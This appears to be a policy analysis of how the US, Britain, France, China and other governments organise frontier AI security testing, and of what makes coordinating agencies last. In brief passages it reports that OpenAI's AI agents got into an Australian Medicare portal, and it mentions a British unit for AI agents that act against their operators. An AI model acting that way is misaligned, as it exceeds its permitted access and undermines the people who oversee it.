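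Secondment also avoids competing with industry pay, since the experts already work for the government. But it only moves them between agencies, as the State Department's difficulties with Africa Command showed. To gain more experts overall, agencies have to recruit from companies and universities. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, blames pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules for making the government uncompetitive. He wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts.

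Divestment rules can require new officials to sell shares that create a conflict of interest. They seriously deter engineers whose wealth is mostly in their employer's stock. But an official with shares in one AI company could profit from giving a rival's model a bad result, so testing is a poor place to relax the rules. Agencies could instead assign engineers who keep their shares to work that doesn't affect those investments, such as building test software that is not yet used to score any company's model.

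The government's new US Tech Force may help with some of this. It recruits mainly early-career technologists for one- to two-year terms and is much more ambitious than earlier schemes, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Biden's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 group. Agencies taking part in the Tech Force include the Commerce, Energy, Health and Homeland Security departments, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). All four were founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce.

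The short terms may be a problem. Munsing and Lamb found that leaders in Key West needed between nine and 24 months to learn their jobs properly, and the task force eventually refused to take anyone for less than a year. It also kept a core of long-serving civilians, and nearly half of its staff had been there for at least six years. A Tech Force recruit could write software for a test much sooner than a leader in Key West could learn the job, but might leave before becoming good at judging dangerous answers. Private companies also help to recruit and train the Tech Force. If those companies include AI developers, a recruit might have to test a model made by her possible next employer.

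### The reserve of outside experts

Trump's planned AI National Security Strategic Reserve is meant for people who don't want to become full-time officials. In NSPM-11, he also told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists more quickly, but provided no money for higher salaries.

It is unclear whether the reserve has begun. OPM had until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts" to establish it, but there doesn't seem to be a public launch notice or call for applicants. The office could have met the deadline by starting to plan, because the White House memorandum set no date for enrolling experts. The memorandum also did not specify how many experts the reserve would have, how much they would work or whether the government would pay them.

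The Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and expected clearance times to be one of the difficulties. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, had already proposed a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, teachers or developers. That is the traditional commitment of an American military reservist (one weekend a month and two weeks a year). Mahmood has proposed a similar part-time reserve for the Tech Force.

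A 38-day commitment would cover one 30-day review of a new model and about a week of training. But the reservist would need a clearance before the review began, and agencies are reluctant to spend months clearing someone they may never call. OPM could start with people who recently left the NSA or the weapons laboratories, because many of them may have clearances that are still active or easier to renew.

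The commission wanted its reservists to be special government employees, a category that lets people keep their outside jobs. Conflict-of-interest law would still generally bar them from official work that affects their employer's finances. A Google engineer therefore couldn't normally help test a Google model, and might not be allowed to test a competitor's either. If Trump's reserve used the same category, academics and retired engineers would be easier to assign to tests, while company staff could advise on less sensitive questions, such as how to secure a data centre.

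Companies may already be lending staff more directly. The Small Wars Journal described an arrangement in which Anthropic engineers with clearances work inside the NSA to help evaluate and protect commercial models, though the details seem to have little public confirmation. Such engineers would know the company's models better than reservists would. But the NSA Director also decides which models are "covered", so anyone paid by Anthropic should have no part in that decision, whether it concerns Anthropic's models or a competitor's.

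## How other governments arrange it

Governments outside the United States also lend staff between agencies and give some officials two posts. They differ most in where they put the people who coordinate the work. Britain kept its AI testers in a science ministry until July 2026, when a new prime minister moved them to the centre of government. France gave the job to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat from the start. In China, Communist Party commissions rank above the ministries and the armed forces.

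A coordinator in an ordinary ministry can ask the defence ministry for help but has no authority over it. A coordinator who works for the head of government usually gets a faster answer, but depends on the attention of a leader with little time to spare.

### Britain's institute and its security partners

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later made it a directorate of the science ministry. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

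The institute already worked on some of these subjects, including in its October 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ministers also announced partnerships with the new name, which were a more practical change. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses.

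The UK government also launched a criminal misuse team in the institute, jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's testers could measure, for example, how often a model writes convincing scripts for investment fraud, while Home Office staff would have a better idea of whether real fraudsters need the help.

A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament added the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency and the closest equivalent to the NSA, but much of the centre's work is public. If the institute finds that a model can break into a controller used in water treatment, the NCSC can find out which British companies have that controller and warn them, and others in GCHQ may know whether a foreign state is trying to attack it.

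The statement also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government had announced in November 2024 with about £8 million in initial funding. It brings GCHQ, the defence laboratory and the institute together with universities, including Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The laboratory studies how AI changes the contest between attackers and defenders, including attacks on AI systems themselves, while the institute concentrates more on what particular models can do.

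British intelligence staff therefore contribute to the testing, but a civilian body leads it, unlike the classified tests under Trump's June order.

### A director from GCHQ and an adviser to the prime minister

Senior staff have moved between these organisations. In autumn 2025, Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. He replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had taken a more senior job in the science ministry. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that Beaumont's appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

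Beaumont's time at the institute resembled a secondment, except that he was in charge. He could direct the institute's testers himself, and he presumably knew whom to call at GCHQ when they needed help. The risk is that a director who may return to an intelligence agency will avoid publishing things his old colleagues want kept quiet. The institute did publish its hacking results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 under Beaumont, so he was willing to release some security findings. His return also gives GCHQ an official who knows the institute's staff and methods.

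Transformer reported that the British and American governments also promised in 2025 to exchange staff between their two testing institutes. This promise isn't evidence that any staff have moved.

Jade Leung was already the institute's chief technology officer when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made her his AI adviser in August 2025. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) says she reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

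This gave the institute a senior technical official who could take a worrying result directly to the head of government. CAISI lacked such an official for most of its existence. But Leung's advice covered economic growth and public services as well as security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later credited her with helping to establish AI Growth Zones, the areas the government sets aside for data centres. An adviser who promotes data centres and also oversees tests of their customers' models has to keep the two jobs apart. The institute also lost part of its chief technology officer's time.

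Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government can still draw on her experience, but the institute no longer has a full-time executive who also advises the prime minister.

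The government did not name a successor when it announced her departure. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, described the search as still under way on 22 October. The next adviser was to cover AI's effect on jobs as well as frontier models and public services, so security might again get only part of their attention.

### Moving the institute to the centre of government

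By then the institute had also changed departments. On 22 July 2026, shortly after becoming prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the science ministry and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out a plan to move the institute, along with AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments.

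Burnham could move the institute closer to the prime minister by announcement because it was part of a ministry and had no statute of its own. A successor could move it elsewhere just as easily.

Several people and bodies now share the work around it:

- The AI Taskforce, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, drives overall strategy. Lord Vallance chairs it, as the government announced in Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).
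- Ilott, the institute's founding director, leads the Taskforce's staff, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).
- Henry de Zoete, who had helped to set up the institute, became its director in August.
- Narayan attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department.
- A cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham announced on 30 November and will chair himself, brings ministers together.

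Ilott and de Zoete both know the institute from its early days, which should make it easier for the Taskforce to work with its testers. It is less clear how the Taskforce and the committee will divide decisions. If the defence ministry wanted a model quickly and the institute wanted more time to test it, the dispute could go to Narayan, Vallance or Burnham. A committee of ministers at least gives the defence secretary somewhere to argue the ministry's case before the prime minister decides.

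The Cabinet Office is closer to the security services than the science ministry was. It has long housed the staff of the National Security Council, where ministers discuss intelligence and defence. But it now also leads the effort to get civil servants to use AI, so the institute shares a department with officials who have reasons to want reassuring test results. The science ministry had a similar conflict because it was responsible for promoting the AI industry.

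The response to a cyberattack in late November was an early example of what the centre can do. Hackers had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said they had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. He ordered an investigation and a review of the lessons for other departments. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, to commission a rapid check of every department's cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A science minister could have suggested such a check but would have struggled to impose it on colleagues.

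The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, criticised the reorganisation, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as adviser, called the abolition of the ministry "a big mistake". Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported their comments, along with industry estimates that the changes could use up six months. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department initially costs at least £15 million, excluding lost productivity.

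Hogarth's worry is reasonable, but the evidence so far is mixed. The institute replaced its director, Beaumont, in August and lost its chief technology officer, Leung, in September. Neither departure clearly resulted from the reorganisation, because Beaumont was an interim appointment and Leung left her posts for personal reasons. Losses among junior testers would be a better measure but would take longer to appear. On 30 November the institute's website still listed it under the abolished ministry, so either the transfer was incomplete or nobody had updated the page.

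### What Britain pays for and what it can test

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to the government's supercomputers and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. A figure for its total staff is harder to find, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes it as growing from dozens of people to hundreds in two years.

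The October 2026 budget gave the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%. Other agencies also received new money. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will look for weaknesses in British networks, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that act against their operators' wishes.

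The new unit could fill a gap that also exists in Washington. If a company's own AI agents got into a British system, as OpenAI's did with an Australian Medicare portal, the unit could investigate while the NCSC helped the victim and the institute examined the model. The three would still need to agree on who contacts the company first, or they could all question it separately at the same time.

Despite its funding, the institute has no right to test models. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, most of which are American. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from it. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Trump administration had asked them to do so until American authorities had reviewed the models, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration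 wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners, including Britain.

According to a letter the institute published that month, Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Part of the problem may therefore have been a general limit on foreign access rather than a complaint about British testing.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others. He credited conversations with the American government, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. His announcement shows that access had at least partly recovered,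 but not whether the institute had received the OpenAI and Anthropic models at issue.

The dispute limits what any British reorganisation can achieve. A prime minister can raise the issue of a blocked model with the American president more easily than a science minister can, and Burnham met Trump in New York that September. But neither minister can order a company in San Francisco to send a model to London, and Britain, unlike CAISI, needs a foreign government's permission for access.

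### Publishing findings about security

Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes research on hacking and other security risks, even though CAISI has mostly stopped. In one study, it compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

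Defenders such as companies can use that result to estimate how soon criminals will have freely available tools as good as today's restricted models. The overall gap is hard for an attacker to exploit because it doesn't show how to carry out an attack.

By the end of the 2025–26 financial year, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and published its first report on trends in frontier AI, according to DSIT, the former science ministry. It also provides free testing software, including a tool called Inspect, so outside researchers can run some of their own evaluations.

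The AI Security Institute's directors can criticise the state of the technology in public, at least when the prime minister agrees. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, released on 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed their uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

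Burnham had asked for the letter to be published and used it the same day to argue for an international agreement on AI. The institute's independence would face a harder test if its staff wanted to publish something that damaged his plans, such as a serious flaw in a model that civil servants were already using. The institute also keeps some findings private, as it did with its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Britain therefore publishes selectively, but much more than the American government currently allows.

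### France's secretariat above the ministries

France created its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before hosting an international AI summit in Paris. The government announced it as a way to bring together four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity.

The four were ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators. If officials wanted to know whether a model was safe for a hospital, LNE could design a repeatable test, Inria could study why the model failed, and ANSSI could check whether an attacker could use the model to access patients' records.

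Two offices steer the group: the economy ministry's directorate for businesses and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister. The SGDSN prepares meetings of the council where the president decides defence questions, and it helps ministries agree on matters such as arms exports. ANSSI is already part of the SGDSN.

With the secretariat in charge, neither side in a dispute has to accept the other's judgment. If the economy ministry wanted to promote a French model and ANSSI had found a serious flaw in it, the secretariat could take both positions to the prime minister's office. Its staff already have clearances and secure systems.

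The arrangement also has weaknesses. A security secretariat is used to secrecy and may publish less than a research institute would. Its staff also deal with terrorism, cyberattacks and other crises, which can take priority over AI testing. INESIA's members kept their own staff and budgets, so INESIA could run short of people in the same way as CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce.

The economy ministry's joint leadership gives industry a voice. This is more sensitive in France than in Britain because France has a leading developer of its own, Mistral, which the ministry wants to succeed. The ministry's involvement could help INESIA get access to Mistral's models, but it also gives the secretariat a reason to let technical staff report bad results without asking the ministry first.

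France's armed forces have a separate agency for defence AI, AMIAD, which the defence ministry created in May 2024 with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. Its engineers build and adapt AI for uses ranging from intelligence analysis to vehicles. The ministry also planned a supercomputer for classified work.

AMIAD was not among INESIA's four founding members. This separation protects military secrets and lets the forces work on their own schedule, but a fault AMIAD finds while adapting a commercial model might not reach the civilian testers. The secretariat is well placed to arrange for such findings to be shared, since its responsibilities cover both defence and cybersecurity, but the founding announcement did not include any such arrangement.

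### China's party commissions

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, not to the State Council, the cabinet that runs the ministries. A ministry therefore can't coordinate civilian and military AI alone, and the bodies with enough authority to do it belong to the party.

Several Chinese Communist Party commissions have some responsibility for AI. The cyberspace commission sets policy for the internet and data, and the national security commission called in 2023 for better governance of AI security. The same year, the party created a science and technology commission and made the science ministry its working office. Xi Jinping chairs the cyberspace, national security and military commissions, so he can settle disputes between them, though only a small share can reach him.

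The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) holds a double post as an organisation. It is a government regulator that can issue rules and, under another name, the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission. When its staff ask a ministry to comment on a draft, the ministry knows they also work for a commission chaired by Xi Jinping.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued interim rules on generative AI in 2023 jointly with six other bodies. These included the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, but not the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the technical guidance for these assessments is about what a model tells its users, including on politics, so a model could pass and still be very useful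 to a hacker.

Chinese law also connects companies to the security services. A 2017 law requires organisations to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Since 2017, a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping has overseen military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

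These documents establish who can make demands, but much less about what actually happens. For example:

- The intelligence law gives officers grounds to ask an AI company for help. It isn't evidence that a particular company has given them its model weights.
- The security ministry may learn of some software flaws before companies fix them, because outside researchers connect it with a centre that runs a national database of flaws. The 2021 rules don't name the ministry as a recipient.
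- Fusion policy shows that party leaders want the armed forces to use civilian AI. A purchase notice or a contract would be much better evidence that a certain laboratory works for them.

Party control does not necessarily make coordination easy, either. Commissions with overlapping subjects can compete for influence, and officials may wait for instructions instead of settling problems themselves. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether coordination is smooth or officials are keeping their disagreements private.

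### Japan, Israel, Australia and Canada

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 in a technology agency under the economy ministry. The government named the National Security Secretariat and the Defence Ministry among the offices that would work with it. A 2025 law created an AI headquarters, led by the prime minister, that includes every cabinet minister. The defence minister therefore has a seat on the body that makes national AI policy. The institute remains in a civilian agency and has no power to compel companies.

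In Israel, a forum called TELEM has helped coordinate the national AI programme. It brings together the Innovation Authority, which supports civilian technology companies, the Defence Ministry's research directorate, the finance and science ministries, and the body that funds universities. TELEM has no budget, so each member decides whether to contribute to a project. This suits shared investments such as a supercomputer, because members avoid paying for a second one, but it would do little to make a reluctant member share a dangerous test result.

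Australia and Canada each placed a civilian AI safety institute in the industry department, and each has an electronic intelligence agency that answers to the defence minister. The best-documented cooperation involves the intelligence agencies, whose cybersecurity centres joined the NSA's AI Security Center and others in April 2024 to publish advice on deploying AI systems securely. Canada launched its institute that November, and Australia announced its own a year later. Because both institutes came later, the advice is evidence of cooperation between allied security agencies, but not between either country's institute and its own intelligence agency.

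### The designs side by side

The British entries cover developments up to the end of November 2026. The other entries mainly describe arrangements as governments set them up in or before 2025, and some details may have changed since.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | Security partners | Publication practice | Changes of leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, under the July 2026 plan; previously the science ministry | Government decision; voluntary agreements with developers | GCHQ and its NCSC, the defence laboratory, the Home Office | Publishes many findings on hacking and other risks; withholds some | New director in August 2026; chief technology officer stepped down in September |
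| France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision; no new legal entity | ANSSI, inside the secretariat; AMIAD is separate | Has taken part in published international tests | New head of the secretariat in 2025 |
| China | Party cyberspace commission and its office, the CAC | Party decisions, national laws and joint rules | Police ministry, formally; the security ministry's role is partly inferred | Publishes rules and lists of registered services | Xi has chaired the cyberspace body since 2014 |
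| Japan | Technology agency under the economy ministry; prime minister's AI headquarters | Government decision for the institute; 2025 law for the headquarters | National Security Secretariat, Defence Ministry | Publishes testing guides and has joined international tests | New prime minister took over the headquarters in October 2025 |

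## What makes coordination outlast its founders

Most arrangements for coordinating frontier AI security are less than five years old, and many still depend on the officials who set them up. Older government bodies offer better evidence of what happens after the founders leave. Political scientists have tracked hundreds of American agencies over several decades, and the Navy's nuclear reactor programme still has its director hold two posts at once, 44 years after its founder retired.

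### Three levels of survival

A coordinating body can survive in name, in function, or in its effect on what agencies do. A committee that reviews alarming results from model tests, for example, survives in name as long as it is on the organisation chart, and in function if somebody still reviews the results, even in another office. Its effect survives only if agencies sometimes act differently because of the review, such as by delaying the use of a model after another agency finds a flaw.

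An agency's organisation, function or name can survive without the others. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board (Lewis 2002, *The Politics of Agency Termination*). In nearly the reverse case, the Selective Service System still registers young men for a military draft, although the armed forces have drafted nobody since 1973. CAISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, still tests models under its new name.

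Researchers disagree about which changes count as the end of an agency. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, describe two approaches. Scholars of political control may count even a new name as an ending, because a politician chose the change. Scholars of institutions count an ending only when the organisation no longer exists in any form. The AI Safety Institute ended in June 2025 under the first definition but still exists under the second, so a count of terminated agencies means little unless the reader knows which definition the researcher used.

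The effect on agencies' behaviour matters most for coordination, but it is hard to observe, and the main studies of agency survival don't measure it. A committee can meet every month even if its members only read out prepared updates and return to their own plans. An agency that changed a test, lent a specialist or dropped an objection after hearing from another member would be better evidence of coordination than regular meetings.

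### Who can end each kind of support

The table ranks five supports from weakest to strongest.

| Support | Who can end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Personal trust | Either person, or anyone who can move one of them to another job | The same day |
| Memorandum between agencies | Usually either agency | Days or months, depending on the notice it requires |
| Presidential directive | The President alone | The same day |
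| Appropriation | Congress, by not renewing it | Usually at the end of the fiscal year |
| Statute giving an official a fixed term | Congress, with the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Months or years |

The ranking of trust and memoranda is a matter of judgement, because the main studies don't cover them. Trust is weakest because the next official doesn't inherit it. A memorandum gives that official a text to follow and can remain in force after its authors leave office, as the 2007 agreement on the Director of Defense Intelligence did. But an agency that loses interest can usually withdraw. A directive is stronger because the agencies can't cancel it, although a president can do so in a day.

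Money works differently, since Congress normally has to provide it every year. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) points out that Congress can close an agency by doing nothing, because an agency without funds eventually dies. A statute gives little protection against this. Congress created the Bureau of Mines by law in 1910, but a new Republican majority denied it money in 1995. Officials dismantled it within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*).

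Funding is easier to keep once an organisation has staff and supporters. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order after Republicans had rejected a proposal to study the idea. By the time Congress moved to establish it in law, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers at work in eight countries. Closing it would have meant fighting the groups that had grown up around it. An interagency AI taskforce rarely has this advantage because its members keep their jobs at their home agencies. Closing it puts nobody out of work, so few people will lobby to save it.

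A president can also protect a function by moving it. In 1986, Congress tried to defund the budget office's unit for reviewing new regulations. It relented after winning what it thought were concessions, but the dispute continued, and the first President Bush later transferred the unit's functions to a council under his vice-president. In 1992, the House voted to stop paying the council's staff, but the Senate restored the money when Bush threatened a veto. The reviews survived both attempts to defund them because the President wanted them.

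A statute that creates a coordinating post with a fixed term is the strongest support for lasting coordination, because only another law can repeal it and the official can plan beyond the next election. But it protects the post better than the official who holds it. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his.

### Do government agencies ever die?

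In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that most of the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973.

In later accounts of his results, Lewis reports 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or about 6%, while Boin and colleagues put the loss at 15%. Both figures can be correct if most of the 421 agencies began after 1923. Only agencies on the 1923 list could be counted as losses by 1973, and 27 is 15% of about 180.

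Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were, as he acknowledged. An agency that began in 1933 and closed in 1943 would be on neither of the lists he compared. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal organisations from President Roosevelt's first term and found that 54% lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close.

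Lewis avoided the gap between the two lists by following every agency from its creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, to find 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had been terminated. Lewis gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, which appears in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

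He then estimated how various conditions changed an agency's hazard rate, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. Three results bear on AI coordination:

- Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Kaufman had found no difference.
- The hazard was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the one in office at the agency's creation.
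- It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders then had less power to block its closure.

A separate budget line made no clear difference. This is consistent with the case of the Bureau of Mines, because an agency without its own line can still get money through its parent department. The finding suggests that a budget line offers little protection once Congress wants an agency closed.

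Kaufman and Lewis disagree less than their figures suggest. Lewis accepts that the government rarely gives up an activity once Congress has authorised it, and that the work of a terminated agency usually passes to another. He counts the Interstate Commerce Commission as terminated, for example, although a new board took over its remaining work. A coordinating role may be harder to transfer, because a new office can take over written procedures but not other agencies' habit of calling a particular person.

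### Agencies that presidents create themselves

Howell and Lewis compared 425 agencies from 1946 to 1995 by how they began. Until 1983, presidents could also create agencies through reorganisation plans, which took effect unless Congress objected.

| How the agency began | Number | Average years it had lasted by 1997 | Share with its own budget line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 180 | 17.6 | 71% |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | 87% |
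| Order by a department or agency head | 172 | 12.1 | 49% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 42% |

These averages don't capture full lifetimes, since an agency that began in 1990 and still exists could count for at most seven years. This probably favours the agencies created by reorganisation plans, which all began early enough to have had at least 14 years or so to survive. Even so, they lasted about as long as the agencies Congress created itself. Congress had a chance to object to the reorganisation-plan agencies and didn't, which may have left them with fewer enemies.

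That possibility also complicates the comparison between laws and executive orders. Howell and Lewis argue that presidents often act alone because Congress can't agree on a law. An agency created that way may have had weak support from the start, and a statute might not have saved it. Agencies created by executive order are also smaller on average. Lewis adjusted for some such differences and still found that statutory agencies lasted longer, but he couldn't measure how much support each agency had in Congress.

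One exception is the NSA, which Howell and Lewis include among the agencies that presidents created by executive order. It has lasted more than 70 years, presumably because every president since Truman has wanted the intelligence it produces.

### How far the findings apply to committees

The statistics from Lewis and from Howell and Lewis exclude advisory commissions and bodies too small to be listed in the government directory. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce and most White House working groups would probably not qualify, so the statistics can't be used to predict how long such groups will last.

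In their review of research on several countries, Kuipers and colleagues found that advisory bodies ended more often than other kinds, as did bodies with a sunset clause, which sets a date or condition for closure. Lewis's estimates imply that agencies designed to be temporary ended at more than three times the rate of others. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians hesitate to close an agency because they can't easily undo the decision and a replacement is expensive. Committees of borrowed officials may be easier to end because closing or restarting one costs very little.

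The first decade seems especially difficult. Kuipers and colleagues report higher risks at about five to ten years old, when an organisation's creators may have left office but it hasn't yet built its own support. Almost all AI coordinating bodies are younger than that.

The New Deal organisations suggest that the best protection changes over time. Distance from the president was a disadvantage in their first six years and an advantage later. New bodies may need a powerful patron to get other agencies to cooperate, but once they have working routines, closeness to one president makes them a target for the next. Keeping the same party in power doesn't guarantee survival either, since a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of the New Deal organisations that didn't survive.

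### Naval reactors after Rickover

Admiral Hyman Rickover built the American nuclear navy while holding posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian nuclear agency. The civilian side later moved to a research agency and then, in 1977, to the new Energy Department. Rickover kept both posts throughout, helped by the strong support he had built in Congress.

His retirement in early 1982 could have ended the arrangement. On 1 February, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to keep it. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) requires the same person to head both units "so that the activities of each may continue in practice under common management". The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, but can be a civilian or a naval officer. Both departments need the President's approval for the appointment.

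Reagan set the director's term at eight years, as long as two full presidential terms. The Energy and Navy secretaries can shorten or extend it only if they agree, so a Navy secretary who dislikes a director's strict safety rules can't remove the director alone. The term protects a director less against a president, who can press both secretaries. Directors can also leave early for a better job, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015 when he became head of the Navy after less than three years as director.

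For more than two and a half years, the order was only a directive, and Reagan could have cancelled it himself. In October 1984, Congress passed a law that kept the order's provisions in force "until changed by law", according to Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012). This removed the next president's power to revoke them. Congress used the President's own text, which the two departments were already following, so it didn't need to draft a new system.

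Congress has kept the arrangement through later changes. When it created a separate nuclear security agency within the Energy Department in 1999, it gave the civilian half of the job to a Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors. The law explicitly keeps Reagan's order in effect (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*). In December 2025, Congress added the same guarantee to Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces (CustomsMobile, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

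The name and function have clearly survived. The effect on behaviour probably has too, because the director can give orders to staff in both departments.

The law is only one reason for this success. The programme has its own engineers and a well-defined job, and the Navy needs safe reactors for as long as it has nuclear submarines. It also had more than 30 years under Rickover to develop its routines before anyone had to replace him. An AI testing group would have none of these advantages at first, and would depend on private companies for the models. Congress could copy the legal design more easily than the conditions that helped it work. Even the law that makes it hard to end the shared leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command didn't prevent Trump from dismissing the general who held both posts.

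### The steering committee of 2021

Section 236 of the fiscal 2021 defence act shows how little a statute can do to make coordination last. According to *DOD: Steering committee on emerging technology*, a summary of the provision, Congress permitted the Defense Secretary to set up a committee on emerging technology and national security threats. Its members were to include the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would write a strategy for changing the military's organisation and investing in technology, then advise the Secretary on carrying it out. The committee was to expire on 1 October 2024.

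Congress amended the provision in the next year's defence act, according to AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216*, so lawmakers had not forgotten it. But it is unclear whether the committee ever met. Senior Pentagon committees often meet without announcing it, so the lack of an obvious public record is only weak evidence that this one did not. The department may also have done the same work through other groups.

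The law's wording was weak from the start because it only permitted the Defense Secretary to create a committee, so he could prevent one by doing nothing. It also added little to his existing powers, since he can call his deputy and senior officers to a meeting whenever he wants. By contrast, Trump's NSPM-11 requires named officials to produce particular documents by a deadline. It ranks below a statute, but it is harder for those officials to ignore while Trump is in office.

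The sunset date made the problem worse. If the Secretary had taken a year to set up the committee, its members would have had less than three years to change budgets that the Pentagon plans well in advance. An official who disliked their advice could have waited for the committee to expire. Stronger wording would have required the Secretary to convene the committee by a set date and to send Congress its strategy, or at least explain why there wasn't one.

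### When durability becomes a problem

Durable bodies can also preserve bad decisions. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warns that if the agencies most protected from presidents also last the longest, presidents will find it harder to manage the executive branch. Voters might elect a president who promises to change a policy, but an agency design chosen by an earlier Congress could obstruct the change. Lewis worries about the combined effect of many such agencies, since each can look sensible when Congress creates it.

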